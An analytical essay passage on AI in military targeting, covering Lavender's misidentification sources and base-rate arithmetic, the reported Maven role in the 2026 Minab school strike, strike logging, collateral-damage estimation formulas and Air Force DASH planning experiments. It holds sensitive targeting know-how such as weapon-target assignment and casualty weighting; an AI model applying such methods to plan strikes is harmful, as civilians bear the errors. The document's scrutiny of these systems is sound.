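B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. A better scoring model would not fix this linkage error, because the score might be entirely right about the person who used to carry the phone. Another officer said Palestinians change phones all the time in war, because they lose them or lend them to friends and wives. The officers also mentioned residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative.

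Wrong labels in the training data can put someone on the list even when every link in their file is correct. One source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said it had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Suppose civil defence workers phone one another at all hours and rush to places that have just been bombed. A model trained on data that labels them as militants will associate those habits with militancy, and ambulance drivers with the same habits may also score highly. The officers said Lavender did sometimes flag police and civil defence workers.

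Even when every link and label is correct, association is weak evidence. A militant's brother may share his house, his family chat group and many of his contacts. A crude model counts these as three separate reasons for suspicion, although all three result from the family tie.

The value of a feature also changes during a war. Suppose that before the war 30 per cent of fighters and 3 per cent of civilians changed phones within a few months, so a new phone multiplied the odds that its owner was a fighter by ten. After heavy bombing, perhaps 60 per cent of fighters and 40 per cent of civilians have new phones, and a new phone multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If nobody retrains the model, it will keep applying the old weight to people who replaced phones they lost in the rubble. Frequent changes of address also become weaker evidence once most of the population has fled.

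Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its warning about phone and address changes came from Israeli military publications. It did not have full access to Lavender's inputs, so it could not determine how much weight the system gave to those changes.

### A base-rate example

Fighters are a small minority of almost any population, which limits how accurate a list of suspects can be. In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters (27,000 people). It wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the 970,000 civilians, but that is 9,700 people. Of the 36,700 people on the list, 74 per cent are fighters.

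In general, if p is the fighters' share of the population, s the share of fighters flagged and f the share of civilians flagged, then the share of flags that are right is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p at 0.03 and s at 0.9, the result depends heavily on f.

| Civilians wrongly flagged | Number of civilians on the list | Total on the list | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 970 | 27,970 | 97% |
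| 0.3% | 2,910 | 29,910 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,700 | 36,700 | 74% |
| 3% | 29,100 | 56,100 | 48% |

To get 90 per cent of its flags right, the system can wrongly flag only about 0.3 per cent of civilians. A vendor could truthfully advertise the version with a 1 per cent false-flag rate as 98.7 per cent accurate, since it classifies 987,300 of the million adults correctly, but most of those are civilians it correctly left off the list.

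The share of correct flags falls as real targets become rarer, as with the trucks in the drone footage. If only 10,000 fighters were left, more than half of the people on the list would be civilians.

A quick check of each person's sex would help somewhat. If half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged civilians were women and the check caught all of them, the share of correct flags would rise from 74 to 85 per cent. But 4,850 civilian men would still be on the list, and more would remain if the system mostly flagged men.

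### Why the true error rate is hard to know

The 90 per cent that the officers reported for Lavender is the share of flags that are right, shown in the last column of the table. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. A random sample of several hundred people is large enough for a useful estimate, since with 300 the margin from chance alone would be between three and four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is how the staff knew whether each person had been correctly marked.

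+972 Magazine says in one passage that the check tested "affiliation with Hamas", but in another it treats people outside Hamas's military wing as errors. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so identifying a civil servant could count as correct under the first description and as an error under the second. One officer wondered whether someone who helped Hamas without being paid, or who had left the organisation years ago, counted as an operative.

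If the people checking the sample use the same loose definition as the people who labelled the training data, they will approve the model's mistakes. Suppose that in the invented territory they accept six in ten of the 9,700 wrongly flagged civilians as members. The measured accuracy will then be about 89 per cent, when the true figure is 74. The checkers may also rely on the same phone records that produced the score, so a wrongly linked phone will look just as convincing the second time. The reported sample also came from one point in the war, so it does not establish the accuracy of later lists made on days with a lower threshold or a broader definition.

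An attack seldom shows whether the target was correctly identified. The dead cannot explain whose phone they were carrying, and a body in a collapsed house does not show whether the person belonged to an armed group. According to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, TRT Haber's Turkish news summary of a +972 investigation, the Israeli army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone it killed whom the system had flagged. If that is true, the army's records would count every flag that led to a death as correct. A yearbook chapter from the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's use of these tools.

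Overall casualty figures are little help in working out how many of the intended targets were the wrong people. The Gaza health ministry's toll does not separate civilians from combatants. IDF officials have estimated that two to three civilians died for every militant, but that estimate counts bystanders together with people targeted by mistake.

Missed fighters are even harder to count, because analysts have little reason to investigate people with low scores. Captured membership lists or payrolls would provide an independent check on some people, although they may be out of date and may mix fighters with office staff. In a better test, analysts who cannot see the scores would investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged people before any attack, using evidence that the model had never processed. That could take hours or days per person, and in a war the same analysts are under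 pressure to produce more targets.

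## Validation: checking that a proposed target is lawful and current

During validation, staff can reject a proposed target before planners build an attack around it. They check whether the description in the target's folder is accurate and current, and whether the force may lawfully attack the target. Software can retrieve and compare stored records in seconds, which greatly speeds up some of these checks. But when the records are out of date, somebody has to observe the place again. US officials say nobody corrected the record on a primary school in Iran, which the target database still listed as a naval facility when American missiles hit the school in February 2026.

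### The checks, from identity to legal advice

Staff first check that the building in the target folder is the one at the aimpoint. Software can match the coordinates to a map of plots and addresses, and flag a folder whose photograph shows a different roof from the latest satellite image. It helps less when one record covers a whole compound, because the owner may have walled off a corner and sold it, and an analyst has to decide which buildings the record still describes.

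The next check is how people use the building now. Change-detection software compares satellite images from two dates and marks differences, such as a new wall or a second gate. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US reviewers look over planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They normally send a target for this comparison if they notice an anomaly, so the software helps only after a person has become suspicious. Running it on every target would remove that limitation but produce many alerts about new sheds and parked lorries. An analyst would still have to find out why someone built the wall, which might take a drone flight at the hour when children would be arriving if the building were a school.

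Software can easily check the age of the information if someone recorded the dates. For example, a program can reject any folder whose newest picture is older than a set limit. Suppose that 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change use each year. If the latest picture of a building is a month old, there is about a 0.2 per cent chance that its use has changed since. If the picture is seven years old, the chance is about 13 per cent, or about 130 buildings on a list of 1,000 with pictures that old. The program has to use the date of the observation rather than the date of the last review, because an analyst may have opened the file last month without looking for anything new.

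A computer is even better suited to comparing coordinates with the no-strike list. It can run thousands of comparisons in a second, but it will find only the places that someone has entered, at the position they entered. Public sources can fill some gaps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to cross-check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and have a person review any mismatch. The absence of a school from a public map is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a war, when classes and clinics move into whatever buildings are still standing.

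Staff then look for independent sources. Software can list every report in a folder and where each came from, but it may not detect that two agencies relied on the same informant, which sometimes only the people who wrote the reports know.

Legal advice comes last in this order, although lawyers may be involved throughout. Software can find the relevant rules and earlier decisions on similar targets, and it can write a first draft of the advice. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to draft legal justifications for strikes. If a target's folder wrongly describes a school as a naval building, a model could draft a competent justification for attacking it without detecting the error.

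Lawyers can have the same difficulty without a language model. Wolf distinguishes between judging one person or bridge to be a lawful target and judging a whole class in advance, such as all active members of an armed group. Once a lawyer has approved a class, the lawfulness of an attack depends heavily on whether analysts put the target in the right class, and the lawyer may know only what is in the folder about that.

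### False corroboration

Suppose an informant reported three years ago that a furniture warehouse held rockets, and an analyst entered it in the target database as a weapons store. A language model is later used to summarize the district from the database, and its summary includes the weapons store. Another analyst cites the summary in her own report, which fusion software adds to the warehouse's folder. An officer who opens the folder sees a database entry, a district summary and an analyst's report, which look like three sources but all rest on the one informant.

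Several independent reports can be much stronger evidence than several that repeat the same one. Suppose the odds that a warehouse is a weapons store are 1 to 10, and a report that it is one is five times as likely if that is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 33 per cent. Two more independent reports would raise it to 93 per cent, but if they only repeat the first, it stays at 33 per cent.

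To catch this, each item in the folder needs a link to the original observation, so that the software can group items with the same origin. An analyst can easily lose the link by retyping a claim without its source, and the software may then treat the claim as new information.

An error can also become more convincing as it passes from one system to the next. A ranking program gives the warehouse a high priority because the commander has asked for weapons stores. A specialist measures its coordinates to within a metre or two, and a planning program assigns an aircraft and a time. Each step after the wrong database entry works correctly, so the folder contains a lot of accurate information about the building, even though the only reason for attacking it is that entry.

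Language models could also start such a chain of errors. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) warns that a partly invented intelligence assessment could lead to a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds. This risk is plausible, but it is not a documented case. At Minab, the reported error began with people and an old database.

### The strike on the school at Minab

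On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg, gives the fullest account of the American investigation. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg anonymously that the missiles were two US Tomahawks.

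The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website, and online maps labelled it as a school, according to an Associated Press report quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). The naval compound was still in use less than 100 yards away.

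Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand as saying that the school served the children of IRGC naval personnel and that Iran was using civilians as shields. Neither claim, even if true, would make the school a military objective. According to *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, a report in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, a UN fact-finding mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes on the day of the strike.

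#### How the record stayed wrong

In March several news organisations reported a preliminary finding that US Central Command (Centcom) had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gave more details. An analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

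Those later reviews show how false corroboration can arise. A building that has passed several reviews looks well checked, but the reviews added little if each reviewer began with the entry "naval facility" and looked only for something that plainly contradicted it.

According to The Decoder, the main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The New York Times reported that the imagery of the Minab site was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the painted walls and football pitch were already there, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Validation also required someone to examine that image, or a newer one, and check whether the building was a school.

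Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, and it remains unclear whether Centcom requested it for this target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Officials in the investigation said the White House's demand for an overwhelming first assault, with more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours, had shortened the time for finalising targets.

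#### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

After a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams at the Pentagon to prevent and examine civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut the staff across several teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. NPR had reported in March that Centcom had one person on this work when the war began.

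Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years, and they included mapping the schools, homes and other civilian activity around a target. The Los Angeles Times cautions that nobody knows whether a review would have caught the error. A reviewer would at least have been looking for civilian sites rather than confirming a military one, as an analyst does.

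#### The differing death tolls

Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said in the first days that 150 students had died. Stewart and Ali, reporting for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm that figure. Military Times later reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Some reports give 168 as the number of children killed, others as the total number of people killed. The Week put the total at 175 or more in March, and the Los Angeles Times put it at nearly 200 in June.

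Zand told Fox News in March that only sources linked to the Iranian government had provided figures. Later counts agree more closely. Bloomberg reported in September that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

#### The investigation and Congress

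Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Centcom. The investigators submitted their work in April, but Centcom was still reviewing it in June. In July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

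The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike, and another at Lamerd on the same day, were war crimes because they were indiscriminate. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

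Members of Congress have mostly been trying to obtain the American findings:

- In March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon. The House letter asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it.
- In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
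- On 13 July, lawmakers again demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
- By October, both chambers had draft defence bills with provisions to force the report's release. The House version set a deadline of 30 days after completion.

The investigation had been nearly complete for months by then. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send a resolution impeaching Hegseth to committee, which CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* describes as effectively killing it. The resolution cited the cuts to civilian-harm staff, according to The Korea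 Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could revive the effort.

As of 22 November 2026 the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site summarising an article in The Atlantic.

### What is known about AI's part

In the first weeks there was no confirmation either way. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that an AI error was possible but hard to judge without knowing what intelligence the system had received. Another expert noted that AI models sometimes change a digit or generate false information. Neither had evidence that such an error had occurred.

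Other early accounts blamed people. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes a New York Times report of 11 March in which officials called new technology an unlikely cause. A week later Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the humans who compile target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. That is a good reason to build such a search into the process, but the software would have helped at Minab only if somebody had set it to run one.

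The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a larger role for AI. They said the site's record, still marked as an IRGC facility, was entered into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

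After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The version in use in February probably had no such check, or a weaker one. If so, staff were relying on a safeguard that was missing or weak, while the company considered data quality the government's job.

The Straits Times, Hindustan Times and EconoTimes have since repeated the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but all three cite Bloomberg, so they do not confirm it independently. Centcom's commander has publicly confirmed that his forces used AI tools in the campaign, but the claim that this target passed through Maven rests on anonymous officials. No public evidence shows that a model misread an image of the school or generated false information about it. It is also not publicly known which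 of Maven's functions processed the record, or whether an on-screen warning would have changed anyone's decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is compatible with the September account, in which people failed to correct the record and then relied on software to catch the error.

### Records of AI use in strikes

Investigators can establish what a system contributed only if someone recorded it. A strike in Iraq suggests that US forces did not always do so. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify targets for the strikes.

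One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. In a joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved. A military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

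The second answer undermines the first, because a lack of indication means little if nobody kept the relevant records. It also means Airwars cannot confirm the claim in its headline. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

Unless a force records which targets its software proposed, it cannot work out whether the software makes errors more or less common. Suppose it carries out 1,000 strikes and later finds that 18 hit the wrong target. If records show that the software proposed 400 of the targets and that 12 of the errors were among them, the error rate is 3 per cent with the software and 1 per cent without it. The force may have used the software for harder cases, but the difference gives it a reason to investigate. Without the records, it would know only the overall rate of 1.8 per cent.

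In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the technology was introduced, but the increase alone does not show that the software caused it, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

Logs also help find the cause of a single error. A useful log would include the software version, the records it used and their dates, the threshold, what the screen showed, and which items the reviewer opened. For the Minab strike, it could show whether anyone saw how old the imagery was and whether Maven could ever access the 2019 remarks. Engineers could then tell whether to repair a database connection, a display or a model. Without a log, they may guess wrong and retrain a model that was working properly, while the bad record remains in the database.

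The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has already created a standard notice to label intelligence products that AI has generated. But an analyst may copy coordinates from one of those products into a target folder without the notice, and an investigator who later opens the folder would then not know that a model produced them.

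## Attack planning: choosing the weapon and estimating civilian harm

Once a commander has accepted a target, planners choose a weapon, a unit to deliver it and a time of attack. Computers can do much of this work well because it is comparing options and doing arithmetic. But the best option depends on how much delay the planners would accept to save a civilian life, and on how well they know who is near the target.

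### Ranking aircraft and weapons

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a target that the software has detected and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. The user compares them on measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through a sensor feed. Maven's single screen replaces the "eight or nine systems" that staff used before. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven also generated plans for US strike units in Iran, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

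For a single target, the software can discard the options that would not work, such as a jet without enough fuel, and sort the rest. The task is harder when there are several targets, because the best choice for one can leave a worse option for another. Suppose jet A could reach a rocket launcher in 10 minutes or the furniture warehouse in 12, while jet B would need 40 minutes to reach the launcher and 15 to reach the warehouse. Jet A is faster to both, but if the software sends it to the warehouse, the launcher has 40 minutes to fire or drive away before jet B arrives. If it sends jet A to the launcher and jet B to the warehouse, both jets arrive within 15 minutes.

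Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. Each pairing of a weapon i with a target j has a cost cᵢⱼ, which may combine minutes, fuel and other things. The software looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total:

minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i attacks target j and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, every target gets one weapon and no weapon gets more than one target. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten jets with ten targets, but standard algorithms find the best pairing without checking every one.

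The problem becomes much harder when several weapons may attack the same target. If one bomb has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the warehouse, two bombs with independent chances of success have a 91 per cent chance. The second adds only 21 percentage points and might be more useful against another target. For large problems, software often finds a good answer that may not be the best one.

### How the formula changes the recommendation

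Suppose the planners have three ways to attack the warehouse. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Minutes until attack | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb from a jet overhead tonight | 10 | 6 |
| Small bomb from a second jet tonight | 40 | 2 |
| Small bomb tomorrow morning, when most residents are out | 540 | 0.5 |

The software scores each option as its delay in minutes plus k times the expected civilian deaths, and recommends the option with the lowest score. The weight k is the number of minutes the force would wait to avoid one expected civilian death.

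| k | Large bomb tonight | Small bomb tonight | Small bomb tomorrow | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 542.5 | Large bomb tonight |
| 60 | 370 | 160 | 570 | Small bomb tonight |
| 400 | 2,410 | 840 | 740 | Small bomb tomorrow |

Whoever sets k at 5 has decided that avoiding four expected deaths does not justify a half-hour delay. An officer who sees only the ranking may not know that anyone made this decision.

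A force could instead tell the software to find the fastest option that keeps expected deaths below a limit. With a limit of ten, the software would choose the large bomb, even if a slower option would kill fewer people. That is hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 57 to minimise civilian harm, if waiting 40 minutes is feasible.

If a system ranks options only by time, distance and fuel, civilian deaths do not affect the ranking, and someone has to consider them in a separate step. CSIS writes that Maven brings information about civilian populations into the same interface, but does not explain whether that information affects the ranking.

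Ammunition stocks can also change which weapon the formula recommends. Croxton reports that the war with Iran showed a need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. That makes sense in a long war, but if small precision bombs are scarce and the formula gives heavy weight to conserving them, it may recommend a large bomb that is more plentiful.

### What goes into a collateral damage estimate

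The US method has five levels of analysis, from an initial check to a casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) calls its tables of weapon effects the foundation of the method. For each weapon, the tables give a radius within which people or buildings may be harmed. The casualty estimate also uses tables of population density and factors for different kinds of weapon. A later version of the document is classified, according to Defense Daily.

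A simplified calculation shows how an analyst might arrive at the estimate of six deaths from the large bomb. The bomb's effects reach 1,200 square metres of floor space in the flats across the lane. A population table gives 20 people per 1,000 square metres at night, so the analyst expects 24 people there. If a quarter of them would die, the estimate is six. The small bomb's effects reach only 400 square metres, which lowers the estimate to two. In the morning the table gives five people per 1,000 square metres, and the estimate for the small bomb falls to 0.5.

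The type of building affects how many of those people would die. A concrete frame may protect people in the back rooms, while brick walls may collapse on them. If half would die instead of a quarter, all three estimates double. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that common line-of-sight tools may not accurately reproduce the effects of a weapon and its fuze, so a technical group has to accredit any tool that estimates how much walls protect people.

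Population data can go out of date quickly in a war. Suppose the table comes from a pre-war survey, and displaced families have since moved into the flats. There are now 60 people per 1,000 square metres at night and 50 in the morning, because few of the new residents have work to go to. The large bomb would be expected to kill 18 people, and the small bomb six tonight or five tomorrow.

The old table therefore gave a third of the true figure for the two attacks tonight and a tenth for the attack tomorrow. It also produced the wrong ranking. With the new figures, the small bomb tonight has the best score at all three values of k. A commander who used the old table with k at 400 would have waited nine hours to save about one life, and given the group time to move its rockets. The estimate of 0.5 looks precise because the multiplication produced a decimal place, which does not reflect the age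 of the survey.

Leaving a school or hospital off the no-strike list can cause an even larger error. In an earlier version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) noted that automated estimates depend on accurate locations for the places on the list. They required commands to update the list at least once a year and warned that delays in passing on changes raise the risk of unintended harm. They also encouraged commands to generate the list automatically from category codes in the target database, including one for civilian schools. If a database lists a school as a naval facility, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab, the software would leave it off the list, and an automated estimate that relies on the list could then leave out the pupils.

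Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the American method of estimating civilian harm, because overestimates restrict attacks needlessly and underestimates leave out likely deaths. Recalibration requires reliable counts of the dead from past strikes, which are often hard to get.

The French armed forces' centre for concepts and doctrine (CICDE, 2014), like NATO, treats the collateral damage estimate as an aid to decisions. An estimate made with software is still an aid, but it is quicker to produce and easier to accept. RUSI says militaries have AI-enabled tools for collateral damage estimates and other targeting tasks. It argues that if forces automate proportionality assessments, the senior people responsible must understand how accurate those assessments are.

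### What language models add

A language model lets planners ask questions about this material in ordinary language. Typically, software searches for reports relevant to the question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. If the search misses a report that displaced families have moved into the flats, the model may draft a sensible-looking plan that does not mention the families. Language models are also unreliable at long calculations, so a careful designer would have a separate program calculate the fuel and bomb effects.

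CSIS lists several such tools in Maven. One answers questions about documents that users upload, and another lets a command set up assistants with its own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. For example, a model might summarise a month of truck sightings as "deliveries on most Thursday nights", which is much easier to plan around than a list of 4,000 detections. But if the drone flew mainly on Thursdays, the pattern might only reflect when it was watching, and the summary could leave that out.

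Models can also draft courses of action, which are outline plans for reaching a commander's aim. A 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features showed an analyst asking an assistant about battlefield conditions, receiving several proposed plans and carrying parts of one forward in the same interface. By 2026, according to Klare, commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. President Trump later ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a contract dispute.

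Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day while Maven was helping to plan the strikes on Iran. This is heavy use, but the figure does not separate strike plans from routine paperwork.

### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public figures on machine-generated plans come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software developers have about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle planning, and military crews try them on simulated problems.

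The second experiment, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI and then built their tools. The final tests compared crews with and without the tools. The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people did, with about the same accuracy.

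Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, gave a much lower figure of 16-fold, quoted in Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026). The published accounts do not explain how the team measured these figures.

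General Claude added that not all the machine's plans would work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An experienced planner would probably catch that, but only by checking the forecast as well as the plan. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to check them. In practice people would look at the few top-ranked plans, so they would depend on the software to rank the good ones first.

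In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and software drew up full courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that the software took under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways, as Ohlund explained to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

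- The organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had no experience with electronic warfare.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the data beforehand so that its software could process them.
- The crews worked with unclassified substitutes for the data and networks they normally use.
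- Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for human performance in general. General Claude's example of an error in the second experiment involved weather, which the third experiment did not fully include. Staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The result is still impressive for two weeks of development, and suggests that software can help a crew that has too much new information to remember. It is weak evidence that the same tool would beat experienced planners working on a familiar problem with messy data.

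The 2026 experiments have not yet produced comparable figures. In May, a larger test called MASH combined tools for working out what actions a crew could take against a target, matching weapons to those actions and building full plans. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports one captain as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and completed five or six in that time with the software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's account of another DASH in July, gives neither speeds nor the share of plans that were usable. The rules of engagement changed during that exercise, which made it a harder and more realistic test.

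### Whether faster planning reduces civilian harm

Faster comparison could protect civilians. Four aircraft, five weapons, three fuzes and 24 possible hours of attack give 1,440 combinations for the warehouse alone. Listing them would take 128 hours at the human crews' rate in the second DASH experiment. Software could estimate the harm from every combination, and might identify one that a tired planner would never have considered, such as a small bomb with a delayed fuze, dropped at ten in the morning, that would destroy the rockets and leave the flats standing.

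The published DASH results cover speed, the number of options and whether plans would work, but not civilian harm. Ohlund said the tools in the third experiment accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. "Risk" might include danger to civilians, or only danger to aircrews. There is also little evidence from actual strikes. Shabibi's study of Somalia found no sign that AI targeting had reduced civilian harm, but the study covered early detection tools rather than planning software.

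An exercise could test the claim by having crews plan attacks on the same simulated targets with and without the software. The organisers would then compare the expected civilian deaths from the crews' chosen plans. They would need their own up-to-date population data, since outdated figures could make a harmful plan look safe in both groups. They would also have to fix the number of targets, because a crew that can plan five or six attacks in the time it once needed for one may use the extra time to look for a less harmful way to attack one target, or to plan more attacks.

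## How much time is saved, and where

People who say that AI speeds up targeting may mean that a force spends less time on each target, or that it attacks more targets in a day. One can happen without the other. A force can strike 1,000 targets in a day even if its staff spent three weeks preparing each one beforehand.

The number of targets a force prepares per day depends on how long each one takes and how many are in preparation at once. If each target takes ten hours, a force that wants 1,000 a day must have about 417 in preparation at any moment (1,000 × 10 ÷ 24). If it cuts the time to five hours and still has 417 in preparation, output doubles to 2,000 a day. But the force could also double its output by assigning more people, without preparing any target faster, so a higher daily total is weak evidence of time saved per target.

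Nominations are a poor guide to the number of attacks, because forces never strike many of the targets their staff propose. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a set of statistics on 30 days of the invasion of Iraq, records 30,542 nominated aimpoints, 25,240 on the target list and 19,898 struck. Some of those struck may never have been on the list, because Air Force Magazine (2003) attributes about 78 per cent of the effort to supporting ground forces, where crews often find targets after take-off. The figures are easier to compare for the Iraqi regime's command of its forces, where staff nominated 4,782 aimpoints and the coalition struck 1,799, or 38 per cent.

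An aimpoint is the spot a weapon should hit, so one large building can have several. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) warns that militaries also count targets, strikes and munitions differently, and that there is no standard ratio between them. In the first week of the 2026 war with Iran, for example, Israel announced 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs.

### Twenty people against two thousand

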